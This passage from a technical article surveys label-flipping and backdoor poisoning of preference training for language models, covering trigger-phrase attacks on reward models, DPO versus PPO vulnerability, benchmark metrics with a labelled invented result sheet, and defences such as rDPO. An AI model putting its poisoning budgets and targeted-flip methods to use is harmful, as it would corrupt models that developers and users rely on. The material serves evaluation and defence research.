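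DPO rarely changes which of two answers is more probable under the model. At its lowest validation loss, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Four public models that developers had tuned with DPO or RLHF ranked only 40 to 42 percent of the pairs in another dataset correctly. Perfect training would typically have reached 93 to 99 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing the log probability by the answer's length raised the models' accuracy to 53 or 54 percent.

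Razin, Lin and colleagues used DPO's loss to train a 1-billion-parameter model to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, but the model didn't generate a single valid route. According to their theory, this happens because the implicit reward depends only on how much training raises an answer's probability. A probability that starts at $10^{-30}$ is still negligible after growing half a billion times. Likewise, a poisoned model's implicit reward may favour the attacker's answers even if the model never produces them.

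### How well implicit rewards generalise

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same preference pairs, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit reward models and the DPO policies' implicit rewards were about equally accurate. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in more than 90 percent of the comparisons. The implicit reward was 3 percent less accurate on average and 7 percent less accurate in the worst case.

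Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit rewards depending more on exact wording. They trained models to rank agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four handwritten answers of each kind. When they reworded the answers, the explicit reward models stayed at 100 percent accuracy, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2 percent, so they nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. With so few answers this is an extreme case, but it shows that raising the probability of one sentence can lower that of another with the same meaning. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were also less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers. They were at least as accurate on mathematics and code, so a change of subject doesn't always hurt them.

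A benchmark should measure implicit-reward accuracy on both the original wording and a paraphrase. If an attack lowers accuracy only on the original wording, the model may have learned particular phrases instead of a general preference. The benchmark also shouldn't treat equal drops in accuracy under DPO and RLHF as equal harm to the reward, because DPO's implicit reward and RLHF's reward model generalise differently.

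In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the length of a model's own answers predicted their implicit reward better in a 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones. Length was also a better predictor when a higher beta kept the policy close to its reference. An attack on length may therefore change the implicit reward by different amounts at different model sizes and betas.

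### Measures of the policy

The most direct measure is the frequency of the target behaviour, which is the share of generated answers that show it. Policy harm is this frequency in the poisoned policy minus the frequency in the clean one. The measure depends on how accurately a detector identifies the behaviour. For example, a search for a company's name also counts answers that criticise the company and refusals that repeat the user's request. If a detector finds 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other answers, the measured difference is only 75 percent of the true one. This calculation assumes that the detector has the same error rates on both policies, so people should check a sample of answers from each.

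A clean scoring model can measure aspects of quality that a simple detector can't recognise. Policy harm is then the drop in average answer score from the policy trained on clean labels to the one trained on flipped labels, with the same model scoring both. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model that also labelled the training data, so its scores were correct by definition. When humans label the data, the scoring model's scores can be wrong, as can the labels.

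A reward model used to grade policies is especially unreliable if it was trained on the same flawed data as the policies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) grades its policies with UltraRM-13b, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but in a test of flipped labels in UltraFeedback, UltraRM-13b could share the dataset's bias toward long answers and give higher scores when an attack makes answers longer. A benchmark should use a second scoring model trained on unrelated data and report any disagreement between the two.

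Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the poisoned policy's answer to the clean policy's, with ties counted as half. If the attack has no effect, the win rate should be near 50 percent. Judges often favour long answers, so a poisoned policy can win by writing more. *AlpacaEval 2*, a widely used test, therefore offers a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result for answers of equal length. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports both this and the raw win rate, and a benchmark for flipping attacks should too. An attack such as RankPoison aims to make answers longer, and length control removes that effect from the win rate, so the benchmark must also report the change in length.

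Win rate dilutes targeted harm just as overall accuracy does. If the poisoned policy loses on every prompt about a topic that makes up 5 percent of the test and ties on the rest, its win rate is still 47.5 percent. The judge should compare answers on the targeted prompts separately.

For attacks on safety, an external harm classifier measures the share of harmful requests that get unsafe answers. This rate also falls when a policy refuses too much. For example, a clean policy might give unsafe answers to 8 percent of harmful requests and refuse 3 percent of harmless ones, while a poisoned policy has rates of 2 and 40 percent. The harm rate alone would show an improvement, though the poisoned policy is far less useful. A benchmark should therefore report each harm rate with the refusal rate on harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble harmful requests, such as how to kill a process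 on a computer. It should also count garbled answers separately because they are neither harmful nor useful.

### Distance from the clean policy

KL distance can detect changes that nobody thought to test for. For full-size models, one estimate comes from sampling answers from the poisoned policy $\pi_p$ and averaging how much likelier they are under it than under the clean policy $\pi_c$:

$$D(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_p}\log\frac{\pi_p(y\mid x)}{\pi_c(y\mid x)}.$$

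The direction of the distance matters. If the clean policy shows a behaviour once in a million answers, the poisoned policy shows it in 30 percent, and the two otherwise behave alike, the distance is 3.5 in the direction above but only 0.36 in the other. The second figure is small because answers sampled from the clean policy almost never contain the behaviour. In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues prove bounds on the distance in the first direction but measure it in the second in their experiments, so their measurements could miss behaviour like this.

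For each test prompt, their policies choose from a fixed list of 100 answers. The list contains the prompt's own two answers and 98 from the training data, most of which answer other questions. The measure therefore depends heavily on how a policy ranks irrelevant answers.

Even two clean runs with different seeds will be some distance apart, and long answers tend to increase the distance because every token contributes. A benchmark therefore needs the distance between clean runs as a baseline. A distance well above this baseline is a reason to read the answers, but doesn't by itself establish harm.

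### Side damage

A fixed set of general tasks can measure side damage, which is harm to abilities the attacker did not target. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) graded policies after PPO by averaging their scores on nine such tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

Suppose that poisoned DPO training brought the same starting model to 57. The model has improved on its starting point, but it has lost more than half of what clean training would have gained. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, who built their test models by flipping different shares of labels at random, use a ratio that captures this. With $J$ for a policy's score and $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, it is

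$$\frac{J(\pi_p)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Despite its name, the normalised drop ratio measures the share of the gain from clean training that remains after the attack, so 1 means no damage. Here it is $2.9/6.2$, or 47 percent. The ratio is applied to rewards in this case, but it works for any score. It allows fairer comparisons between models with different starting scores, but becomes unstable when clean training barely improves the model.

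The average score can hide a collapse on a single task, so the benchmark should report the score for every task. A score may also drop for a trivial reason, such as a change in answer format that stops the grading program from extracting the result.

### What RewardBench 2 can supply

Public benchmarks already provide carefully checked pairs for measuring the reward. *RewardBench 2*, the successor to the benchmark used to test SAFER, has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

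| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding a letter |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Declining requests that a model should not fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that addresses the question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers over any wrong one |

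About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so a fall of 60 points on safety alone lowers it by 10.

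The four-answer format also magnifies drops in accuracy. If errors on the three comparisons were independent, a reward model with 90 percent pairwise accuracy would succeed on 73 percent of prompts, and one with 80 percent would succeed on 51 percent. A ten-point drop on pairs would become a 22-point drop on the four-answer test. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why drops on the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

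The ties domain is useful because part of its score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Flips that shrink this gap could lower the score even if the rankings stay correct.

In a label-flip benchmark, *RewardBench 2* is best suited to finding side damage to the reward. It contains no trigger phrases and no pairs built around an attacker's chosen topic or company. Each of its safety items contrasts one refusal with three answers that comply, so a reward model that scores every refusal higher would do well on them. Its answers also come from many models and may differ from those the policy under test will write.

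Other reward-model tests cover some of these gaps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists current ones, including *Long-form RewardBench*, which checks sensitivity to answer length, and *Personalized RewardBench*, which checks whether a reward model follows a particular user's preferences. The policy still needs its own test, because *R-Align* (2026) found that reward models with similar benchmark scores can train policies of very different quality.

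### A sample result sheet

The sheet below uses invented numbers to show how a benchmark could report one attack. The imagined dataset has 40,000 training pairs, of which 2,000 concern fraud. The attacker flips the labels on 1,000 of the fraud pairs, chosen by DPO score. The clean row gives scores, and the other rows give changes from it in points, with 95 percent intervals over five seeds and the test items.

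| Run (invented data) | Reward harm: accuracy, all pairs | Reward harm: accuracy, fraud pairs | Policy harm: unsafe answers about fraud | Side damage: harmless requests refused | Side damage: general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.0% | 90% | 6% | 4% | 60.0 |
| Uniform random | −0.5 ± 0.4 | −2 ± 4 | +1 ± 3 | 0 ± 1 | −0.1 ± 0.5 |
| Pool random | −2.0 ± 0.4 | −40 ± 8 | +8 ± 4 | 0 ± 1 | −0.2 ± 0.5 |
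| Deletion | −0.5 ± 0.4 | −10 ± 5 | +3 ± 3 | +1 ± 1 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Poisoned | −3.5 ± 0.5 | −70 ± 6 | +17 ± 5 | −1 ± 1 | −0.3 ± 0.5 |

In this invented case, flipping random fraud pairs accounts for about half of the policy harm, and choosing which fraud pairs to flip adds the other 9 points. The intervals in the table cover only each run's difference from the clean run, so estimating the uncertainty in those 9 points requires a paired comparison between the random and chosen flips. The general-task scores show no clear harm to general performance.

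A full sheet would add the remaining measures and state the training method, beta, decoding settings and graders. It should not combine the columns into one score, because an attack that makes a model help with fraud could then get the same total as one that makes it worse at arithmetic, though a developer would need different tests to catch them.

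## How much damage to the reward reaches the policy

In the invented result sheet, the reward and the policy got worse together, but this doesn't always happen in published experiments. In some, the reward model ended up preferring the wrong answers while the policy trained on it hardly changed. In others, the policy changed while reward accuracy stayed almost the same.

### A reversed reward model and an unchanged policy

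Rando and Tramèr (2023) provide the clearest example of a damaged reward and an intact policy. They added a trigger phrase to randomly selected prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, flipped the labels of those pairs and trained reward models on the result, using two sizes of Llama 2. They measured each reward model's accuracy on about 2,200 held-out pairs, once without the trigger and once with it on every prompt.

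They also tried two other selection rules. The oracle attacker flips the pairs with the largest gap between a clean reward model's scores for the harmless and harmful answers. The single-topic attacker flips only pairs about murder. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward models.

| Flip budget | No trigger, random flips | Trigger, random flips | Trigger, oracle flips | Trigger, single-topic flips |
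|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 26.9% | – |

A budget of 0.5 percent is only 212 flips. They lowered accuracy under the trigger by 31 points and cost nothing on ordinary prompts. The larger reward model fell from 76.3 to 45.1 percent. (The fall from 75 to 44 percent in the paper's introduction matches the average of the two sizes.)

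Rando and Tramèr consider all three selection rules about equally effective, though random flips did the most damage at 0.5 percent and the other two rules did clearly more than random flips at 3 percent. With one figure per setting and no error bars, it's hard to say whether either difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with PPO for one epoch and had them answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the answers, so that only the answers could affect the score. The trigger made the answers clearly more harmful only once 5 percent of the pairs were flipped, and more so at 10 percent.

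The threshold was the same for policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the paper concludes that size doesn't affect robustness. But both policies learned from 7-billion-parameter reward models, so the comparison didn't test larger reward models.

A second epoch of PPO was one of two changes that made the attack work with 3 percent of the pairs poisoned. The policy was then trained on more triggered prompts in total than with 5 percent and one epoch, but the attack was weaker, so the share of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their total number.

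The other change was to flip only pairs about murder. The policy then misbehaved on that topic but much less on others. The damage to the reward model spread across topics. After training on 3 percent single-topic flips, it was right on only 30.2 percent of triggered test pairs, which covered all kinds of harm.

On prompts without the trigger, the average clean reward held steady at every budget, but not all the answers were useful. In samples that Rando and Tramèr print, both policies trained with 10 percent flips answered several untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis, which a harmfulness score treats as safe.

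### Why the damage can stop at the reward

Part of the gap comes from how one reads the accuracy figures. At 42.5 percent accuracy, the reward model trained with 212 flips scores the harmful answer higher in only 57.5 percent of pairs, a weak reversal of its original preference. Fully reversing a model that was 73.3 percent accurate would lower its accuracy to 26.7 percent. The 212 flips caused about two-thirds of that drop, and flipping 5 percent of the labels caused nearly all of it. A policy trained on the 212-flip model gets little consistent reward for writing harmful answers.

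This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy hardly differs between budgets of 4 and 5 percent. Rando and Tramèr found that the margin by which the reward models scored harmful answers higher kept growing with the budget, and accuracy doesn't measure that margin. More flips also put more triggered prompts into PPO, because PPO reused the prompts from the preference data.

Their main explanation is that PPO learns from answers the policy produces, which an attacker who flips labels neither writes nor labels. The policy has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. Suppose the starting policy complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and PPO samples one answer for each of the 2,127 triggered prompts at a 5 percent budget. Only about two harmful answers would get a high reward in the first pass. If the policy complied with one request in ten, more than 200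 would.

Rando and Tramèr's policies may have had such a head start, since they were fine-tuned on the chosen answers from the poisoned dataset, including those from flipped pairs. Rando and Tramèr write that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that, with Llama 3 8B, the trigger made answers more harmful after PPO only if the attacker had poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data. The 5 percent threshold may therefore be too low for a developer whose fine-tuning data is clean.

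Fine-tuning on the poisoned data wasn't enough by itself either. When Rando and Tramèr left out PPO, the trigger didn't work on new prompts and topics.

They also suggest that RLHF resists attacks because it already copes with annotators who disagree. This explanation is less convincing, because disagreement enters through the reward models' training data, and the reward models were the part of the pipeline that a few hundred flips could damage.

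### Preferences that DPO learns but the policy rarely shows

A similar gap appears in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model where the damage could stop. The evidence is an experiment in an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), which used two public models already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF. Each model was then trained with DPO for one epoch on HH-RLHF pairs, 10 percent of which were poisoned.

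The attacker supplied the poisoned answer pairs instead of flipping the labels on existing ones. In each pair, the chosen answer expressed a negative view of AI and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. The topic of AI itself served as the trigger, so the attacker added no phrase.

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, before and after DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
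| Poisoned training pairs in which the attacker's answer is more probable | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get a negative answer | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
| Win score on the HH-RLHF helpfulness test | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |

The paper's tentative explanation is that DPO trains the difference between two answers and doesn't directly raise the probability of either. The attacker's answer can become more likely than the other answer even as the probability of both falls, and the policy then writes something else.

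The near-total reversal on the training pairs is unusual. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that DPO rarely changes which of two answers is more probable. The answers in a poisoned pair probably differ little except in their stance, so a small change in the model could reverse their order in many pairs.

The comparison also sets preference figures for training pairs against answers to new prompts. The gap might mean that the models learned a general preference that didn't carry over to their answers, or only that they memorised the training pairs. Preference accuracy on held-out poisoned pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. It also reports only one run per model, so the difference between 30 and 7 percent may be partly due to chance.

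Hilel and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind when they planted false facts using DPO on 2,000 pairs, 10 percent of them poisoned. The effect reached 11 percent of multiple-choice answers, measured against the model before any tuning, but only 5 percent of open-ended ones. A multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how often a model will write the bad answer.

### A changed policy behind a steady accuracy

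RankPoison had the opposite result. It lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by only one point but made the policy's answers longer than the clean policy's on 73 percent of prompts. Safety accuracy doesn't measure length, but three studies without an attacker show that even accuracy on the relevant quality only loosely predicts the policy's behavior.

Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then optimised a policy against each reward model, both by picking the best of 1,280 sampled answers and by PPO without a KL penalty. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and checked how well the accuracy of the other nine predicted the quality of the policies optimised against them.

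The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean accuracy ranks the policies perfectly. Reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The PPO figure is uncertain, since a later comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models found a correlation of 0.48 without a penalty.

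Matching the test prompts to the policy's task improved the correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality less than one might expect. Accuracy on safety prompts correlated at 0.69 with policy quality on safety prompts under best-of-1,280, but at 0.53 under PPO. For mathematics, the correlation under PPO was only 0.15. Benchmark designers still need targeted accuracy to measure how the flips changed the reward, but they shouldn't use it to predict harm to the policy.

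For PPO, the most informative test pairs had a high-quality chosen answer and a medium-quality rejected one. PPO moves the policy toward answers that score well, so mistakes among good answers affect it more than mistakes among bad ones.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise. Let $a$ be its accuracy and $d$ the share of a policy's apparent gain in reward that is real. They solved the relation numerically, but for normally distributed rewards and noise it reduces to

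$$d = \cos^2(\pi a).$$

At 75 percent accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 70 percent accuracy, only 35 percent is. Some of the measured results fell well away from this curve even though the labels were flipped at random. A targeted attack violates the curve's assumption more severely because its errors favour one kind of answer. The policy can then collect reward by repeatedly writing that kind of answer, and an average over all pairs gives little idea of how much.

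Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. Their accuracy varied with how long they had trained, and those for relevance ranged from 49 to 69 percent. When the researchers ran PPO with each reward model, the best policy for every task came from one of moderate accuracy.

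The evidence for this is weak because the three independent reward models that graded the policies were only 70 to 78 percent accurate, about the same as the best reward models in the experiment. They may not be able to rank good policies reliably. Picking the best policy from many runs also favours policies that scored well by chance.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that more varied rewards let a policy explore more kinds of answers. The best reward models gave more varied rewards for relevance and completeness, but less varied ones for factuality.

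Razin, Wang and colleagues give a more precise account of why variation matters. Their reward variance measures how much the reward differs between answers that the policy is likely to write. If $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, they prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy, so it holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

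Their experiment used the public reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback answers, all labeled by ArmoRM. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. They then trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, using three seeds per reward model.

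Training on the compressed model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM itself. Across the seven reward functions, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The compressed model helps to make the accuracy correlation negative, and seven reward functions is a small sample. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model can start to lose true reward.

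Applied to flipped labels, this theory fits what Rando and Tramèr saw. Suppose that a policy answers a triggered request harmfully with probability $p$, and that the poisoned reward model scores every harmful answer $g$ points above every harmless one. The reward variance on that prompt is

$$p(1-p)\,g^2.$$

With a reward gap of $g=2$, the reward variance is 0.004 if the policy complies once in 1,000 times and 0.36 if it complies once in 10. The same poisoned reward model therefore gives the more compliant policy a signal 90 times as large. Doubling the gap quadruples the variance, which would explain why the policy can change after accuracy has almost stopped falling.

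Razin, Wang and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another, and they observed this with public reward models. A poisoned reward model may therefore do much more damage to one policy than to another, so a benchmark that publishes poisoned reward models should test each with more than one starting policy.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

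Researchers often say that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning* credits Pathmanathan and colleagues with establishing this and adds its own results. All the experiments in the table used triggered flips in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The last column gives the budget at which the policy clearly changed.

| Study | Training | Models | Choice of flips | Epochs | Measure of harm | Budget |
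|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Random | 1 | Clean reward | 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, about 7B | By DPO score | 5 | GPT-4 rating; clean reward | 0.5% to 1% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | The same | Random | 5 | The same | About 4% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | DPO | Qwen3 1.7B | Random | 1 | Requests answered, judged by hand | 1.5% |
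| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | PPO | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3 8B | Random | 1 | Requests answered, judged by hand; clean reward | No clear change at 5% |

The familiar contrast between 0.5 percent for DPO and 5 percent for PPO compares selected flips with random ones. With random flips for both, the budgets are about 4 percent for DPO and 5 percent for PPO, which is no real difference given the noise in both experiments. Even this comparison isn't fair, because five epochs of training helped the attack on DPO and poisoned fine-tuning data may have helped the attack on PPO.

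*Sequential Data Poisoning* provides better evidence because it used random flips and clean fine-tuning data for both methods. On Qwen3 1.7B, flipping 1.5 percent of the pairs was enough with DPO, but flipping 10 percent wasn't enough with PPO, even with poisoned fine-tuning data.

Another of its tests used Llama 3 8B, with one trigger in the fine-tuning data and a different one in the preference data. After DPO with 1 percent of the pairs flipped, the mean clean reward was −5.23 on prompts with the preference trigger and 1.14 on prompts with no trigger. PPO with 3 percent flipped produced an almost negligible shift.

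The two methods differed in beta, in the weights they trained, and in learning rate, which was 0.000005 for DPO and 0.00008 for PPO. The difference in beta could matter a lot. In the exact solution that both methods aim for, a poisoned reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by nearly half a billion at DPO's beta of 0.1, but by only about 800 at PPO's 0.3, assuming the PPO code doesn't rescale the rewards. If the harmful answer starts out a million times less likely than a refusal, it becomes more likely than the refusal only at the lower beta.

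Experiments with plain label flips do not consistently show a larger effect under either PPO or DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RankPoison made answers 36 percent longer in Wang and colleagues' PPO experiment with LLaMA-7B and 29 percent longer in Kusaka and colleagues' DPO experiment with Llama-2-7b. On HH-RLHF, the increases were about 30 percent with PPO and 108 percent with DPO, but Wang and colleagues used only the harmlessness pairs, while Kusaka and colleagues apparently used the whole dataset.

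Theory doesn't answer this question either. Yang and colleagues analyse how flipping a label affects DPO and the training of a linear reward model, but not how damage to the reward model affects the policy then trained with it.

DPO and PPO give different results even without an attack. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the same base models with both methods on the same preference pairs, up to 60,908 per dataset. PPO did better overall, with an average gain of 2.3 points on safety, but lost 2.5 points on truthfulness. A test of flipped labels therefore needs a clean run for each method, so that existing differences aren't counted as damage from the attack.

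The starting model also matters. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4 percent when the starting model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Further fine-tuning on the preference data helped, as did removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe. Most of the fine-tuning examples in *Sequential Data Poisoning* also came from Alpaca, so its DPO results may partly reflect a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data.

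DPO is probably easier to poison than RLHF with triggered flips if the fine-tuning data is clean, though the size of the difference is unknown. For plain flips, it is unclear which of the two is easier to poison.

Many developers run both methods in sequence. *Sequential Data Poisoning* tested DPO followed by PPO, with 5 percent of the reward model's pairs flipped. A backdoor from the fine-tuning stage mostly disappeared during clean DPO and didn't return, but a backdoor from flipped DPO labels was still there late in PPO training. PPO's resistance to flips in its own data therefore does little to protect against flips in an earlier DPO stage.

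### The experiment that would decide it

A fair comparison would start RLHF and DPO from the same model, fine-tuned on clean data, and use one record of which labels to flip, so that every run trains on the same poisoned pairs. The flips should be random, because choosing pairs by DPO score favours attacks on DPO, and choosing them by a reward model's scores favours attacks on RLHF. Both methods should train the same weights, either all of them or LoRA adapters of the same size.

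Experimenters could tune beta separately for PPO and DPO on clean data until the two clean policies end up about equally far from the starting model, measured by KL distance. Using one value of beta for both isn't enough, since its effect in PPO depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Experimenters should also repeat the test at a second KL distance, in case the result depends on how far the policies move.

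DPO and PPO differ in two ways that matter here. PPO learns from a reward model instead of the labels themselves, and it learns from the policy's own answers instead of those in the dataset. Two intermediate runs can separate these differences:

| Run | What judges the answers | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Poisoned labels | Dataset |
| DPO on relabelled pairs | Poisoned reward model | Dataset |
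| DPO on fresh pairs | Poisoned reward model | Policy |
| PPO | Poisoned reward model | Policy |

If relabelling the dataset's pairs with the reward model weakens the attack, the reward model must be smoothing out some of the flips. If the attack weakens only with fresh pairs, the policy is protected because it doesn't write the harmful answers. If only PPO resists the attack, the cause lies in the algorithm or its settings. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* trained DPO on fresh answers labelled by a reward model, so the intermediate runs need no new methods.

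Running the four rows with five seeds each, on clean data and at budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, takes 120 policies and 30 reward models. The main result for each row would be the budget at which the policy answers half of the triggered harmful requests. Experimenters should also measure explicit or implicit reward accuracy on held-out pairs with the trigger, to see whether a resistant policy never learned the flipped preference or learned it without acting on it.

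The whole set is worth repeating with a starting model that already complies with about one harmful request in ten. If PPO resists flips mainly because the policy seldom writes a harmful answer, most of its advantage over DPO should disappear. Plain flips toward longer answers would also test this explanation, because any policy already writes some answers that are longer than others.

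## Testing defences against flipped labels

A defence against flipped labels changes the training data or the loss, and either change can make a model worse when nobody has attacked it. Testing a defence therefore takes four kinds of run. In this invented example, a higher score means a better policy:

| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 60 | 57 |
| Attacked data | 50 | 55 |

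The defence lowers the model's score by 3 points on clean data, and an attack lowers the defended model's score by another 2. An attacked model therefore scores 5 points below the clean, undefended model if it has the defence, and 10 points below if it doesn't. If the probability of an attack is $p$, a developer expects to lose $3+2p$ points with the defence and $10p$ without it, so the defence improves the expected score only when $p$ is above 37.5 percent.

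The run on clean data has to use the same defence settings as the run on attacked data. Many defences have a setting for the expected number of flips, and setting it to zero for the clean run would hide any harm the defence does to the model's performance. Developers who need a defence can't choose the setting this way, because they don't know whether their data is clean.

### Precision and recall against the flip record

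Some defences also flag the pairs that look flipped, so they can be scored in two more ways using the flip record. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that the attacker flipped, and recall is the share of the attacker's flips that the defence flagged. Both need a comparison with chance, since flagging 30 percent of the pairs at random gives a recall of about 30 percent.

Natural label errors distort both precision and recall. In the earlier example of 100,000 pairs with 25,000 wrong labels, 5,000 random flips left 27,500 wrong, because 1,250 of the flips corrected a label that was already wrong. A perfect error finder would flag exactly those 27,500 pairs. Its precision against the flip record would be 14 percent and its recall 75 percent, because the natural errors would count as false alarms and the corrected labels would count as misses.

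Experimenters can get around this by also running the defence on the unflipped dataset and comparing the two lists of flagged pairs. The perfect finder flags 3,750 pairs only in the attacked dataset and 1,250 only in the clean one, and together these are the attacker's 5,000 flips. With a real defence, some flags will also change by chance, and a second clean run with a new seed would show how many.

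### Losses that assume random flips

The oldest defences leave the data alone and change the loss. Let $t$ be the explicit or implicit reward gap in favour of the answer marked chosen, and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that the developer believes to be wrong. Label smoothing treats every label as partly reversed:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(t)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-t).$$

Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, then 48 percent of the total weight falls on wrong preferences. The optimal reward gap on a clear-cut pair shrinks from 0.41 without smoothing to 0.08 with it.

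Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed term instead of adding it. Their loss, rDPO, is

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(t)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-t)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $L$ be the ordinary loss under the correct label and $L'$ the loss under the wrong one. A correct label contributes $(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'$ and a flipped label $(1-\varepsilon)L'-\varepsilon L$, both divided by $1-2\varepsilon$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the $L'$ terms cancel on average, leaving exactly $L$. However, the corrected loss is noisier. In theory, rDPO with log-linear policies needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs for the same guarantee, or 25 times as many at a 40 percent flip rate.

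In a test with film reviews, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a sentiment classifier label 10,000 training pairs, then flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. The average reward of a GPT-2 policy fell from 0.99 to 0.88 with DPO and to 0.83 with label smoothing, but stayed at 0.99 with rDPO. Using rDPO's correction in a reward model raised the average reward after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94.

The cancellation requires the flip rate to be about $\varepsilon$ in every group of similar pairs, but an attacker has no reason to spread flips evenly. Suppose the attacker flips 30 percent of all labels, but 70 percent of those on one topic. Plain DPO learns a reversed preference on that topic, with a gap of −0.85. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, rDPO cancels the minority of labels, which are the correct ones on this topic, so its loss there averages out to exactly $L'$, as if every label were wrong.

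### Discounting labels that surprise the model

A loss can also give less weight to labels that the model finds improbable, which needs no estimate of the flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, do this with Dr. DPO. With $\ell_i$ for the DPO loss of pair $i$, they minimise

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big).$$

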